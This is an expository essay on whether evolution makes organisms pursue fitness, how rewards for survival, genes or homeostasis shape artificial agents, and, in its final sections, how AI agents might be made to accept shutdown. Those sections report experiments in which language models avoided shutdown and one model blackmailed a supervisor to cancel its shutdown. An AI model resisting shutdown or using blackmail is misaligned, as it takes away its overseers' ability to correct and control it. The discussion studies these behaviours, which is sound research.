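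An agent's fitness score can depend on other animals even when they have no effect on its life. Sober imagines four cows in the corners of a large pasture. Two always have two calves each, and the other two each have either one calf or three, with equal probability. Every cow has two calves on average, but the second pair's expected share of the calves is only about 48%, because any extra calves they have also increase the total. As with Gillespie's nests, the disadvantage almost vanishes in a large population. Sober infers that when luck varies between individuals, fitness is not a propensity of the organism alone, since it depends on the size of a population that may never influence its reproduction.

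Okasha suggests that evolution may therefore have settled for creatures that care about their absolute number of offspring, or about things like food and sex that lead to offspring. He compares this with cooperation among relatives. An agent concerned only with its own payoff might refuse to cooperate with its sister when selection favours cooperation, and evolution seems to have solved this problem by making people care about their kin. Making them care about what fraction of all offspring are theirs would be much harder. If evolution hasn't done that, we should expect animals to violate expected utility theory when they face a mixture of shared and independent risks. Rats do violate the independence axiom in experiments, in roughly the way people do, but this is weak evidence for Okasha's suggestion, since they could do so for reasons unrelated to shared risk.

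### Samuelson's objection

One could ignore the individual's offspring and tell every agent to maximize long-run growth. The economist Paul Samuelson objected when investors drew this advice from Kelly's rule. According to Brennan and Lo, he argued that maximizing the geometric mean return is optimal only for people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth.

Suppose an investor's utility is the square root of her wealth. Each year she can either bet all her wealth on a gamble that multiplies it by one or four with equal probability, or choose a safe investment that multiplies it by 2.2. The gamble multiplies her expected utility by (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, and the safe investment multiplies it by √2.2, or about 1.48. She should therefore gamble every year, however long she intends to invest. After a century, she has only about a 10% chance of being richer than if she had always chosen the safe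 investment, but her expected utility is three times as high. The fact that she will probably end up poorer doesn't show that her choice is mistaken, because she cares enough about the very large fortunes to accept the odds.

Brennan and Lo think the case for the geometric mean is much stronger in population biology, because there it is used to predict which types will spread, not to advise an agent. If types differ only in how they handle a shared risk, and reproduce independently of one another, the type with the highest long-run growth rate almost certainly becomes the most common, whatever its members want. Similarly, patient Bob outlasts Ann in Blume and Easley's market without trying to. Samuelson's objection applies again if growth is proposed as a goal for an agent. Because selection favours growth-maximizers, we should expect to find them after many generations, but this gives an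 agent with other preferences no reason to adopt theirs.

### Two ideas of utility

Even where fitness works mathematically as a utility function, the two may be different kinds of quantity. Okasha examines this through a dispute between the economist Maurice Allais and defenders of expected utility. Allais thought people have two separate reasons to avoid a gamble: extra money may be worth less and less to them, or they may dislike risk itself. In an example from Hansson, a professional gambler turns down a coin toss for three copies of a book and takes one copy for certain. He denies being risk-averse and says he chose this way because he has no use for a second copy. Defenders of expected utility reply that a utility function only represents a person's preferences, so there is no further fact about which reason he acted on.

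In biology, the two reasons are distinct. Suppose an animal can have five units of food for certain or an even chance of one or nine. Selection may favour the safe option because the ninth unit of food adds fewer offspring than the second. It may also favour it when every unit adds one offspring, if all the gamblers get the same outcome in each generation, because the gambling type then multiplies by 3 per generation in the long run instead of 5. A biologist can tell these cases apart by counting the offspring that each amount of food produces, without offering the animal a gamble.

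Okasha therefore argues that fitness is closer to utility as Allais understood it. He also finds a parallel with theories in which people weight outcomes by something other than their true probabilities. McNamara showed in 1995 that selection favours behaviour that gives extra weight to years in which the population does badly. In the population where 31% gamble, the correct weights are 60% for bad years and 40% for good ones, although both are equally likely. With these weights, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, the same as playing safe.

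The parallel is real, but it doesn't show that evolution favours irrational agents, because an agent with Grafen's score makes the same choices using the true probabilities. Okasha explains that the two descriptions don't conflict, since one treats the prizes as numbers of offspring and the other as relative numbers.

Calling fitness an animal's utility is also riskier because fitness can be measured without observing the animal's choices. Under the orthodox view, we construct a utility function from an agent's preferences, so a consistent agent can't turn out to have been maximizing something else. A biologist who says that an animal maximizes fitness has named the quantity in advance, and the animal's choices may not maximize it.

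*Inclusive Fitness as a Measure of Biological Utility* (2022) raises a related doubt about whether the utility that biologists attribute to organisms is inclusive fitness. In the helping game, Hamilton's inclusive fitness and Grafen's 1979 score fitted the animals' behaviour equally well. But if an animal could choose its partner, Hamilton's score would make it indifferent between a partner that helps and one that doesn't, because it excludes all help received, while Grafen's would favour the helper.

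## Do organisms shaped by selection have fitness as their goal?

Inclusive fitness can correctly summarize an ant's behaviour even if the ant doesn't calculate relatedness, so the summary doesn't establish which goals the ant itself represents and pursues. Most animals' goals are probably more immediate things than fitness, such as food, warmth, safety, sex and, in social species, rank.

### Late feedback and hard calculations

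An animal could learn to increase its fitness directly only if it could tell which of its actions increased it. The songbird from the first section breeds in two springs on average if it lays five eggs each time. If it had to learn what to eat from the number of its young that reached breeding age, it would get about two results in its life, and the weather would affect both. It couldn't learn from many of its grandchildren, because they would hatch after its death. It can instead learn from hunger and taste at every meal.

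The bird could instead try to work out in advance how each feeding place would affect its survival, its chances of mating and the prospects of its young. That calculation was manageable for the animal with two adult ages, but a real bird has far more possible states and doesn't know the odds.

Nearer goals, such as status, avoid both problems as long as they reliably go together with leaving descendants. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes that studies of small-scale societies have often found that richer and higher-ranking people have more children, although there are many exceptions. A person in such a society who wanted status would often have left more descendants than average without aiming to.

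### Agents that do better when they pursue something else

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea on simulated agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, called a reward, after each step and learns to act so that its rewards add up to as much as possible. The researchers kept the reward separate from the agent's fitness. They tried many reward rules r, let agents live and learn under each, and recorded the fitness F(h) of each life history h. The best rule is the one that maximizes

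E[F(h)],

where the average covers both the environments that an agent might be born into and chance events during its life.

In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and the bird can't see it until it gets there. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans its moves with a model of the world that it builds from experience, but this model doesn't record where the bird has already looked. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

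Birds that received a reward only for eating ate 1.09 worms on average. They kept expecting food where they had found it before, and got stuck. Birds that moved at random ate 60.5. Under the best rule that Singh and colleagues found, birds ate 408.7 worms. The reward for each step under this rule was

0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action that the bird last took ten steps ago therefore earns 0.89, about six times as much as eating a worm. The reward for novelty makes the bird search the corridors systematically, and the smaller reward for eating makes it stop to eat when it finds something.

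In the other experiment, an agent lived in a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of its corners. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate at the next step. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The researchers tested 54,000 reward rules. The best one for this version gave a positive reward for having eaten, and gave a hungry agent −0.01 if it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this rule opened boxes throughout the first half of their lives, even though they found no food. By the time food appeared, they had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them. They then moved back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both, while agents rewarded only for eating tended to wait beside one box until it closed.

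Some rules made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat. So a nearer goal can also reduce fitness if it is given the wrong weight.

The best rule was bound to do at least as well as a reward for fitness alone, because the researchers included that reward among the candidates. The size and cause of the difference matter more. Singh and colleagues explain that a simple reward for fitness would be enough for an agent with unlimited time, an unchanging environment, and a learning method good enough to find the best behaviour. Their agents needed other rewards because they had short lives and flawed models. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion about people. An agent that fully understood the world would do best by maximizing its expected number of descendants, but one that doesn't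 understand it may do better if it also values things like eating and sex for their own sake.

The researchers chose the candidate rules with these small worlds in mind, so we can't infer from the simulations which goals natural selection would produce. Pursuing fitness is probably harder than the simulations suggest, though, because "fitness" in them meant meals, which for a real bird are already a near goal with quick feedback.

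### Do smaller families pay off later?

Humans are better able than birds to pursue fitness itself, since they can understand what affects the number of their descendants. Yet people in rich countries have small families. Some evolutionary researchers have proposed that these families maximize fitness in the long run, because parents with two children can spend more on each, and the children's wealth might eventually lead to more descendants than a family of six would produce.

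Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) argue that modern people have fewer children and more wealth than would maximize fitness. In Kaplan's account, people evolved to seek wealth and status and to balance family size against them. This favored fitness when wealth and status helped children survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's education, but nearly all children survive anyway and few people are too poor to have children.

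Kaplan, Lancaster, Bock and Johnson tested the longer-horizon explanation in 1995 with about 7,100 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. They found that the men with the most children also had the most grandchildren. If the explanation were correct, men with a moderate number of children should have had the most. Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, but they didn't have enough additional children to make up for their smaller numbers.

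The benefit of having fewer children might appear only after the grandchildren's generation. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) followed 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009. The cohort members had an average of 1.7 children each.

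The number of descendants rose roughly in a straight line with the number of children, among families of both high and low social position, with no peak at a moderate family size and no sign of flattening for the largest families. Smaller families brought social advantages. Cohort members whose parents had seven or more children got school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than those whose parents had one or two. Some of the advantages of a small family were still visible among the parents' great-grandchildren, but they did not lead to more children.

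Goodman and colleagues combined the generations in one measure of long-term fitness. They used each living descendant's age, sex and existing family to estimate how many more children the descendant would have, then multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member. A grandchild who will have one more child adds ¼ × 1 = 0.25, while a young great-grandchild who will have 1.8 children adds ⅛ × 1.8 = 0.225. A child who is too old to reproduce adds nothing, because that child's contribution is already counted in later generations. The measure correlated at 0.84 with a cohort member's number of children and at 0.97 with the number of grandchildren.

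The number of children therefore explained about 71% of the variation in estimated fitness, making it a much better predictor than it was for the song sparrows. But the sparrow study looked further ahead, while the Swedish estimate relied mostly on grandchildren and great-grandchildren and assumed that 2009 birth and death rates would continue. The Swedish estimate would miss an advantage that appeared only later, such as wealthy families surviving a famine that killed many others. One such disaster could affect fitness more than several ordinary generations, as with shared risk among seeds.

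The study also compares people who chose different family sizes, so it can't show exactly how having another child would have affected the same person's results. People who want large families may pass this wish to their children, which would make the benefit of each extra child look larger than it is. But only a strong effect of this kind could hide a peak near two children, and the Swedish data show little sign of such an effect. People whose parents had seven or more children had only about 0.05 standard deviations more children than people whose parents had one or two, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

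A wish to avoid having more children than one could support may have raised fitness in earlier conditions and lowered it in twentieth-century Sweden. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) studied three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern health care. Among landless families, each extra birth brought a smaller gain in fitness because a smaller share of the children in large families survived to adulthood.

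### The argument over humans and AI

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, often cite human evolution as a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness in our ancestors, but that human behaviour stopped reliably promoting it when humans developed new technology, including contraception, much faster than selection could respond. By analogy, an AI system trained on one objective might pursue something else once it becomes more capable.

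*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Nate Soares, writing as So8res, 2022) separates the claim about humans from the claim about AI. Soares thinks the claim about humans should be uncontroversial, and he supports it with several thought experiments. In one, a person is offered the chance to have their enjoyment of beautiful scenery replaced with mechanical reasoning that does more for their fitness. In another, the person would be killed and replaced by a being that used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. A fitness maximizer would accept both offers, but most people would refuse them. Soares adds that parents would probably still love their children if the children somehow stopped having genomes.

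Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects in a comment on Soares's post that this last example depends on an arbitrary definition. Our ancestors' history is consistent with selection for DNA and also with selection for the information DNA contains, however it is stored. If information counts, parents whose children move onto computers have not necessarily lost fitness. Another commenter would count ideas as well as genes, in which case a person who dies childless after founding a school could have high fitness.

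Another disagreement about the bearer of fitness comes from a commenter who argues that because people share nearly all their DNA, preserving one's genes mostly means preserving humanity. If two people's genomes are 99.4% identical, a stranger carries 99.4% of the same DNA letters as you do, and your own child about 99.7%. Saving two strangers then preserves almost twice as many matching letters as saving your child. Relatedness in Hamilton's sense is one half for the child and zero for a stranger, so by that measure, saving your child counts for more. Relatedness is the relevant measure for natural selection because selection changes the frequencies of competing versions of a gene, and DNA that everybody carries can't become more common.

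Human population growth is a success in absolute numbers, but it can't show that individual people make the choices that would leave them the most descendants. A commenter called lc has an imaginary speaker argue that humans must be good at maximizing fitness because there are now eight billion of them. This argument treats fitness as a property of the species. Martin Randall replies that inclusive fitness doesn't apply to species, which can evolve to extinction, as the consumers did in Parvinen and Dieckmann's model.

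Other disagreements are about the time scale. Shoshannah Tekofsky replies to Soares that humans are mediocre fitness maximizers whose surroundings have changed too quickly. She expects selection to now favour people who want children, regardless of their sex drive. The commenter tailcalled agrees that such people should eventually prevail, but points out that they are a small minority today.

Whether the typical person pursues fitness then depends on how we weight people. Suppose 5% of the population wants as many descendants as possible and leaves two successors each per generation, while everyone else leaves 0.8. If children always share their parents' wishes, about 84% of the population five generations later will descend from that 5%. The typical person alive today therefore pursues fitness if we weight people by their descendants five generations later, but not if we count everyone equally.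 Real change would probably be much slower, because people from very large families in the Swedish cohort had hardly more children than others.

Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, thinks the usual argument is wrong even about selection. He imagines a breeder who has 100 moths and wants lighter ones. Thirty-six carry two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 carry one light and one dark copy, and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. The light variant's share of gene copies rises from 60% to 67.5%. If each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies, the light variant's fitness is 45 copies per original copy and the dark variant's is 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favoured lightness, but the breeder wanted light moths and could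 have bred them without calculating fitness.

In nature, Sotala writes, the traits that selection favours keep changing. For example, light moths had an advantage over dark ones until pollution reversed it. Human ancestors came to want sex and children, and to want to look after their children, and people still want these things. He notes that people limited their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, also have smaller families than farmers. Modern parents with few children might therefore be responding to their circumstances much as their ancestors did.

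Sotala is right that selection for a trait needn't produce a desire for fitness, but his description of selection is incomplete. If the trees turned black, the breeder would keep choosing light moths, while bird predation would start to favor dark ones. A list of the traits that succeeded in the past can't explain that switch. The light moths and the later dark ones both left more surviving offspring than their rivals. Fitness is the selection criterion in both periods, although neither the birds nor the moths represent it.

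Much of the dispute disappears once we define fitness in terms of copies of an individual's genes over a few generations. The Swedish evidence suggests that most people could have left more descendants by having more children. A commenter called TekhneMakre gives the simpler example that sperm banks pay their donors, when men who wanted to spread their genes would pay to donate.

Randall replied that sperm banks accept only 1 to 10% of applicants, that customers pass over many of the men accepted, and that the rules for donors make it harder to find a partner. These drawbacks are real, but they probably don't explain why so few men apply. If an applicant had a 5% chance of acceptance and accepted donors averaged ten children, each application would produce half a child on average. That is nearly a third of the average lifetime number of children in the Swedish cohort, and the applicant wouldn't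 have to raise the child.

Sotala expects AI systems to pursue what they are trained for more reliably than humans pursue fitness, because designers can keep the training criterion constant. The simulated birds cast doubt on this view, because their fitness was always the number of worms eaten, yet the best reward rule gave most of its weight to novelty.

Quintin Pope, another commenter on Soares's post, argues that the human case tells us almost nothing about AI. Evolution could change our ancestors' brains and sources of reward only through their genes, while their values formed during their lives. Those ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, and feedback about it was rare and late. Training adjusts an AI system's network directly, and the system will probably have some concept of human values during training. James Payor replies that training, like evolution, keeps whatever small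 changes improve the score, regardless of how the system gets its results. He also doubts that our ancestors lacked any relevant concept, because people have long cared about having many descendants and a powerful family. This dispute is about how training shapes a system's goals, so choosing a bearer and a horizon for fitness doesn't settle it.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Soares's critics can defend almost any account of human goals because so many accounts fit what people do. Alex Flint remarks in the same discussion that people who are determined to can explain their visible behaviour as the pursuit of nearly anything. Some young adults, for example, decide that money is what they value, and gradually make it true.

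Part of the problem is mathematical, because different rewards can make the same behaviour best. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to the reward at every step, doesn't change which behaviour is best for an agent with a fixed lifespan. The same can be true of subtler changes. Suppose a bird gets five extra points whenever it enters a thicket and loses five whenever it leaves. The gains and losses cancel over a long life, so the best long-run way to forage stays the same. Someone who watched the bird only after it had learned the best way to forage couldn't tell whether it had this extra reward. Watching it learn might help, since such rewards can speed up learning, as Singh and colleagues note.

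An animal's goal is even harder to identify when several outcomes always occur together. If sweet fruit always contains energy and energy always helps an animal to breed, an animal that pursues sweetness will make the same choices as one that pursues energy or descendants. We can tell these goals apart only in an environment where the outcomes occur separately. The following table applies this test to three possible human goals.

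| Environment | Someone who wants sex | Someone who wants to raise children | Someone who wants to spread their genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contraception | Has sex | Has sex | Has sex |
| Reliable contraception | Uses it freely | Stops using it to start a family | Uses it only if waiting leads to more descendants |
| A clinic seeks sperm or egg donors | Has no reason to donate | Has no reason to donate | Donates as often as possible |
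| An unrelated child needs a home | Has no reason to adopt | May adopt | Adopts only if this helps relatives or future descendants |

The first row doesn't distinguish between the three goals, but the other rows do. Most people use contraception for much of their lives, few donate sperm or eggs, and some adopt unrelated children. A mixture of the first two goals fits this behavior much better than the third goal does.

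Psychologists have used a similar method to test whether animals explore only to find food. In Clark Hull's theory of motivation, animals have a few built-in drives, such as hunger and thirst, and come to value other things by associating them with satisfying those drives. A signal that has come to mean food loses its appeal if food stops following it. Exploring does not lose its appeal this way, and children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate it with much else. As Singh and colleagues recount, hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Such results led most psychologists to conclude that exploring is rewarding in itself.

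An animal's behavior in a new environment can mislead us about its goals if the animal doesn't understand that environment. A bird that sits on a plastic egg may want chicks and mistake the egg for a real one. Such a mistake can't explain contraception, because people who use it know that it prevents births and usually use it for that reason.

Constraints and mistakes are harder to rule out. Tekofsky counts a person as a fitness maximizer even if fear keeps them from doing what they know would be best, because fear limits their options. She also suggests that parents who choose small families may overestimate how much their children's wealth will increase their number of descendants. If we can freely assume hidden fears and false beliefs, we could say that anyone, even a monk, is pursuing fitness.

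The idea becomes testable again if we specify a person's beliefs and limits in advance. Researchers could tell parents about the Swedish results and see whether they then wanted more children. Those who had stopped at two because they wanted many descendants should change their minds, while those who wanted their children to be well educated would have no reason to. Rob Bensinger proposes a sharper test for people who already want very large families. If poorer and unhappier children went on to have more children themselves, a parent who cared only about fitness would be tempted to raise their children to be poor and unhappy, and a parent revolted by the idea would have some other goal.

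## What happens when artificial agents are rewarded for surviving or reproducing?

We can only infer an animal's goals, but a programmer can write survival or reproduction directly into what an artificial agent learns from. In the standard form of reinforcement learning, which *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* sets out, the agent learns to maximize the expected value of

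R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …,

where R(t) is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor.

The simplest survival reward is one point for every step that the agent is alive. The expected reward at step t is the probability of being alive at that step, so the expected discounted total is the agent's discounted expected lifetime. A programmer who uses this reward chooses a horizon, through the discount factor γ; an environment, which is the simulator used for training; and a bearer, which is the thing whose survival earns points. In the video game Tetris, the bearer is a single game. The agent "dies" when the blocks reach the top of the screen, but the program that chose the moves starts another game and keeps learning.

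Two natural survival rewards, a point for each step survived and a single penalty of −1 for dying, may also specify different objectives. They rank policies identically if the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step and the game has no time limit. An agent that dies at step T earns (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) under the first reward and −γᵀ under the second, and both are higher when γᵀ is lower. But if the game lasts at most 100 steps and the agent doesn't discount, the points measure expected lifetime, while the penalty measures the chance of surviving to the end. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of immediate death and otherwise lasts the whole game, while another always dies after 95 steps. The first policy earns fewer points on average (90 against 95) but has a smaller expected penalty (0.1 against 1).

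### Rewards for shared genes

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each of their agents a genotype, which is a list of numbers standing for gene variants. The similarity h between two agents is the share of positions at which their lists match, so the genotypes 1111 and 1110 have a similarity of ¾. An agent's "inclusive reward" is its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by their similarity:

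inclusive reward of agent i = Σⱼ h(i, j) × payoff of agent j.

This inclusive reward was tested in prisoner's dilemmas, in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. The reward gives the partner's payoff a weight of h, so cooperating changes the agent's reward by hb − c, which is an increase when h is greater than c/b.

The first experiment had 64 agents, one for each possible genotype with six genes and two variants per gene. Each agent could recognize its opponents but couldn't see their genes. By trial and error, the agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose genetic similarity to them was above c/b. Agents that received only their own payoffs always defected.

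In the second experiment, agents couldn't tell opponents apart. They lived in eight communities of eight genetically identical members, and most of their connections were inside their own community. Cooperation was more common when there were fewer connections between communities and when b was larger relative to c. Some agents cooperated even without the inclusive reward, but more did so with it.

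Rosseau and colleagues say that these results match Hamilton's rule. The match in the first experiment is close to guaranteed, because the threshold follows from the reward by simple algebra. The experiment shows that simple learners can find the behaviour that earns the most reward, at least when they look only one interaction ahead, as these agents did. The reward also counts payoffs twice, like one of the scores in the helping game. That score led to the right choices only when costs and benefits added together, as they do here.

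Similarity also differs from relatedness. If we calculate relatedness for the 64 agents' genes in the same way as for the helping game, two agents with similarity h have a relatedness of h − (1 − h), or 2h − 1. Agents that match at half their genes, as strangers do on average, therefore have a relatedness of zero. Suppose that b = 2.5 and c = 1. Under the inclusive reward, an agent should cooperate with the 42 agents, including itself, that share at least three of its six genes. Under Hamilton's rule with relatedness, it should cooperate only with the 7 that share at least five.

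Rosseau and colleagues also propose, but have not yet tested, three rewards for a richer game world in which agents would forage, fight and reproduce. The table compares two lineages over 100 steps without discounting. Each lineage starts with one agent and has no outside relatives.

| Reward | Amount at each step | One copy alive throughout | Ten copies for 30 steps, then none |
|---|---|---|---|
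| Longevity | Sum of h over the different genotypes alive | 100 | 30 |
| Replication | Change since the last step in the sum of h over all agents alive | 0 | −1 |
| Combined | Sum of h over all agents alive | 100 | 300 |

The longevity reward counts a genotype once however many copies exist, so it is higher for the lineage that lasts longer. The combined reward counts every copy and is higher for the larger lineage. Under the replication reward, each death cancels an earlier birth, so the total depends only on the number of copies at the start and end.

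If agents discount future rewards, the replication and combined rewards are the same objective. An agent identical to the one receiving the reward, born at step t and dying d steps later, adds γᵗ − γᵗ⁺ᵈ to the replication total, which is exactly 1 − γ times what it adds to the combined total. The two rewards therefore rank policies the same way, provided that there is no end date, the population stays bounded, and the calculation includes births and deaths after the original agent's death. One of the two might still be easier to learn from.

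The longevity reward trains an agent to make its genes last, but if each gene has only two variants, the agent could earn more by letting its own genotype die out in favor of unrelated ones. It earns 1 point per step while its own genotype is the only one alive. It would earn 1.5 if its own genotype had died out but three different genotypes, each matching half of its genes by chance, were alive.

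According to Rosseau and colleagues, Abrantes and colleagues tested the combined reward in 2020, and the agents learned to survive and reproduce in a world with teams. Rosseau and colleagues hope that gene-based rewards will produce more varied alliances and increasingly complex strategies, as each agent's improvements create new problems for the others, but their own network games are too simple to test this.

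### Rewards for a steady body

A point per step gives an agent little guidance about what keeps it alive. Homeostatic reinforcement learning instead rewards an agent for keeping internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, close to fixed set points. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define "drive" D as the distance between the body's present state and its set points, and reward as the reduction in drive:

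reward = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose that temperature is the only variable, its set point is 38°C, and drive is the number of degrees between the two. An agent gains 2 points if it warms from 35°C to 37°C and loses 2 if it overheats from 38°C to 40°C.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent who discounts future rewards maximizes these rewards by minimizing its total discounted distance from the set points. Without discounting, the gains and losses cancel, as they do under the replication reward, so an agent could nearly freeze and warm up again with no net loss of reward.

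The theory can explain why animals prepare for disturbances before they happen. In one experiment, animals received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop disappeared. On the ninth day they received the signal without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same anticipatory response.

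Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, see it as an advantage that rewards come from the agent's needs, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer decides what to reward. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) adds that the set points aren't arbitrary, because the agent's viability depends on them. This is plausible for animals, whose set points evolved, but a robot's designer still has to choose them, and they may not cover everything the robot needs to survive. If they cover only battery charge and motor temperature, for example, the robot can meet them while rolling towards a cliff.

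The reward also omits survival itself. An agent already at its set points can only lose reward by moving away from them, so its future rewards can never add up to more than zero. If something destroyed it instantly, before any variable changed, its total would be zero, so it has no reason to avoid such a death. A designer could fix this by treating death as a very large deviation, but would then have to decide how large, and so how much the agent should sacrifice to live longer.

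### Rewards for predictability

Living things stay alive partly by avoiding unusual conditions. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that receive a higher reward for being in more familiar states. The reward for reaching state s is

log p(s),

where p(s) is the probability that the agent's model gives to s, based on the states it has encountered so far in that episode. A state with a probability of 50% earns about −0.7, while one with a probability of 1% earns −4.6.

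These agents learned to play Tetris almost perfectly without any reward for playing well, because clearing rows keeps the board in a familiar state. In a shooting game, they learned to dodge fireballs. Simulated humanoid robots learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff, while agents rewarded for novelty jumped off.

Some of the agents also learned to tolerate surprise for a while. In a maze where enemies chased them, they searched for doors to a safe room, where events would be more predictable. They found the room only when they were also rewarded for exploring.

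Berseth and colleagues chose worlds in which things go wrong unless the agent acts. They expected poor results on most Atari games, where the world changes less by itself, and they concede that in a static world their agents may find a trivial solution. Critics raise the same problem for the free energy principle, a theory that living things act to minimize surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection that a creature that wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room forever.

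Defenders reply that surprise depends on what the creature expects. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, animals have innate or learned expectations, such as not being dehydrated, so a dark room without water would soon become very surprising to them. This answers the objection for animals, but not for Berseth and colleagues' agents, which form their expectations from recent experience and would come to expect darkness if they started in a dark room.

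Giving an agent fixed expectations would keep it out of the dark room, but those expectations would then largely specify its goal. Keramati and Gutkin point out that drive can be defined as surprise, −ln p, so a set point is in effect a state the agent always expects. The expectations needn't concern survival. When Berseth and colleagues started the Tetris agent's model with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its blocks to match.

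### An agent with no preference for lasting longer

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants artificial agents that don't care how long they keep running, so that people can always shut them down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training them to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent may prefer one ten-day life to another, but it has no preference between any ten-day life and any twenty-day life, however good or bad either is. Having no preference here means choosing at random. Thornley and his colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way by reducing their reward when they repeatedly chose lives of the same length.

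In practice, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it runs, but it can make some lengths more likely, perhaps by hiding from its operators. Thornley compares this to a shop that chooses your ice cream flavour by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the owner to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference among lengths won't spend time or energy to make one more likely. Resisting shutdown almost always takes some of either, so the agent won't resist.

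He illustrates this with an agent that wants to make paperclips.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a short life | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if life is short | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if life is long | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length and allows shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip in both cases.

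The main objection is that such an agent would be reckless. Suppose an agent earning money for its user can work for $1 or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running later. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works, but only a 1% chance if it steals. The expected total is $100 from working and $3 from stealing, yet the agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more than working whether or not the agent is still running later.

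Thornley replies that the agent would at least let us shut it down, and we could then retrain it to dislike stealing. This is a good answer if people notice the theft and can undo the damage, but a much weaker one if a single action causes irreversible harm. He also discusses cases where an agent might arrange in advance for something else to resist shutdown on its behalf, but he expects these to be rare because such arrangements would use up resources.

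Under this proposal, the designer still has to choose a horizon. To let an agent make long-term investments, Thornley adds conditions under which the agent sums an option's value across all possible lifespans, ignoring how the option changes their probabilities. Suppose one option earns $1 immediately and another earns $3 later, but only if the agent is still running. If short and long lifespans have equal weight, the options score 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. If the designer gives the short lifespan more than twice the weight of the long one, the agent takes the immediate dollar.

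### Do language models try to stay in operation?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that methods for making agents accept shutdown greatly reduce their performance, and questions whether the danger justifies that loss. Much of the current evidence comes from language models that can carry out tasks on a computer. Their developers didn't reward them for each step they survived, so any preference for staying in operation would have to come from other parts of their training.

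In one experiment that Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models avoided shutdown and continued in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to accept shutdown reduced this rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

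Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour shows a goal of survival or only an attempt to finish the assigned task. Thorstad finds the maths results unsurprising, because the models had been told to complete a task and shutdown would interrupt it. He cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) at Google DeepMind, who found that clearer instructions on how to shut down eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have increased resistance in a model with a goal of survival.

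The blackmail is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, since the model was trying to stop the shutdown itself. But it may have valued staying in operation only as a means to another goal. Bostrom and others have long argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent continues to exist. Thorstad replies that an agent may also have goals that favour shutdown, such as respecting people's wishes, so it won't necessarily resist.

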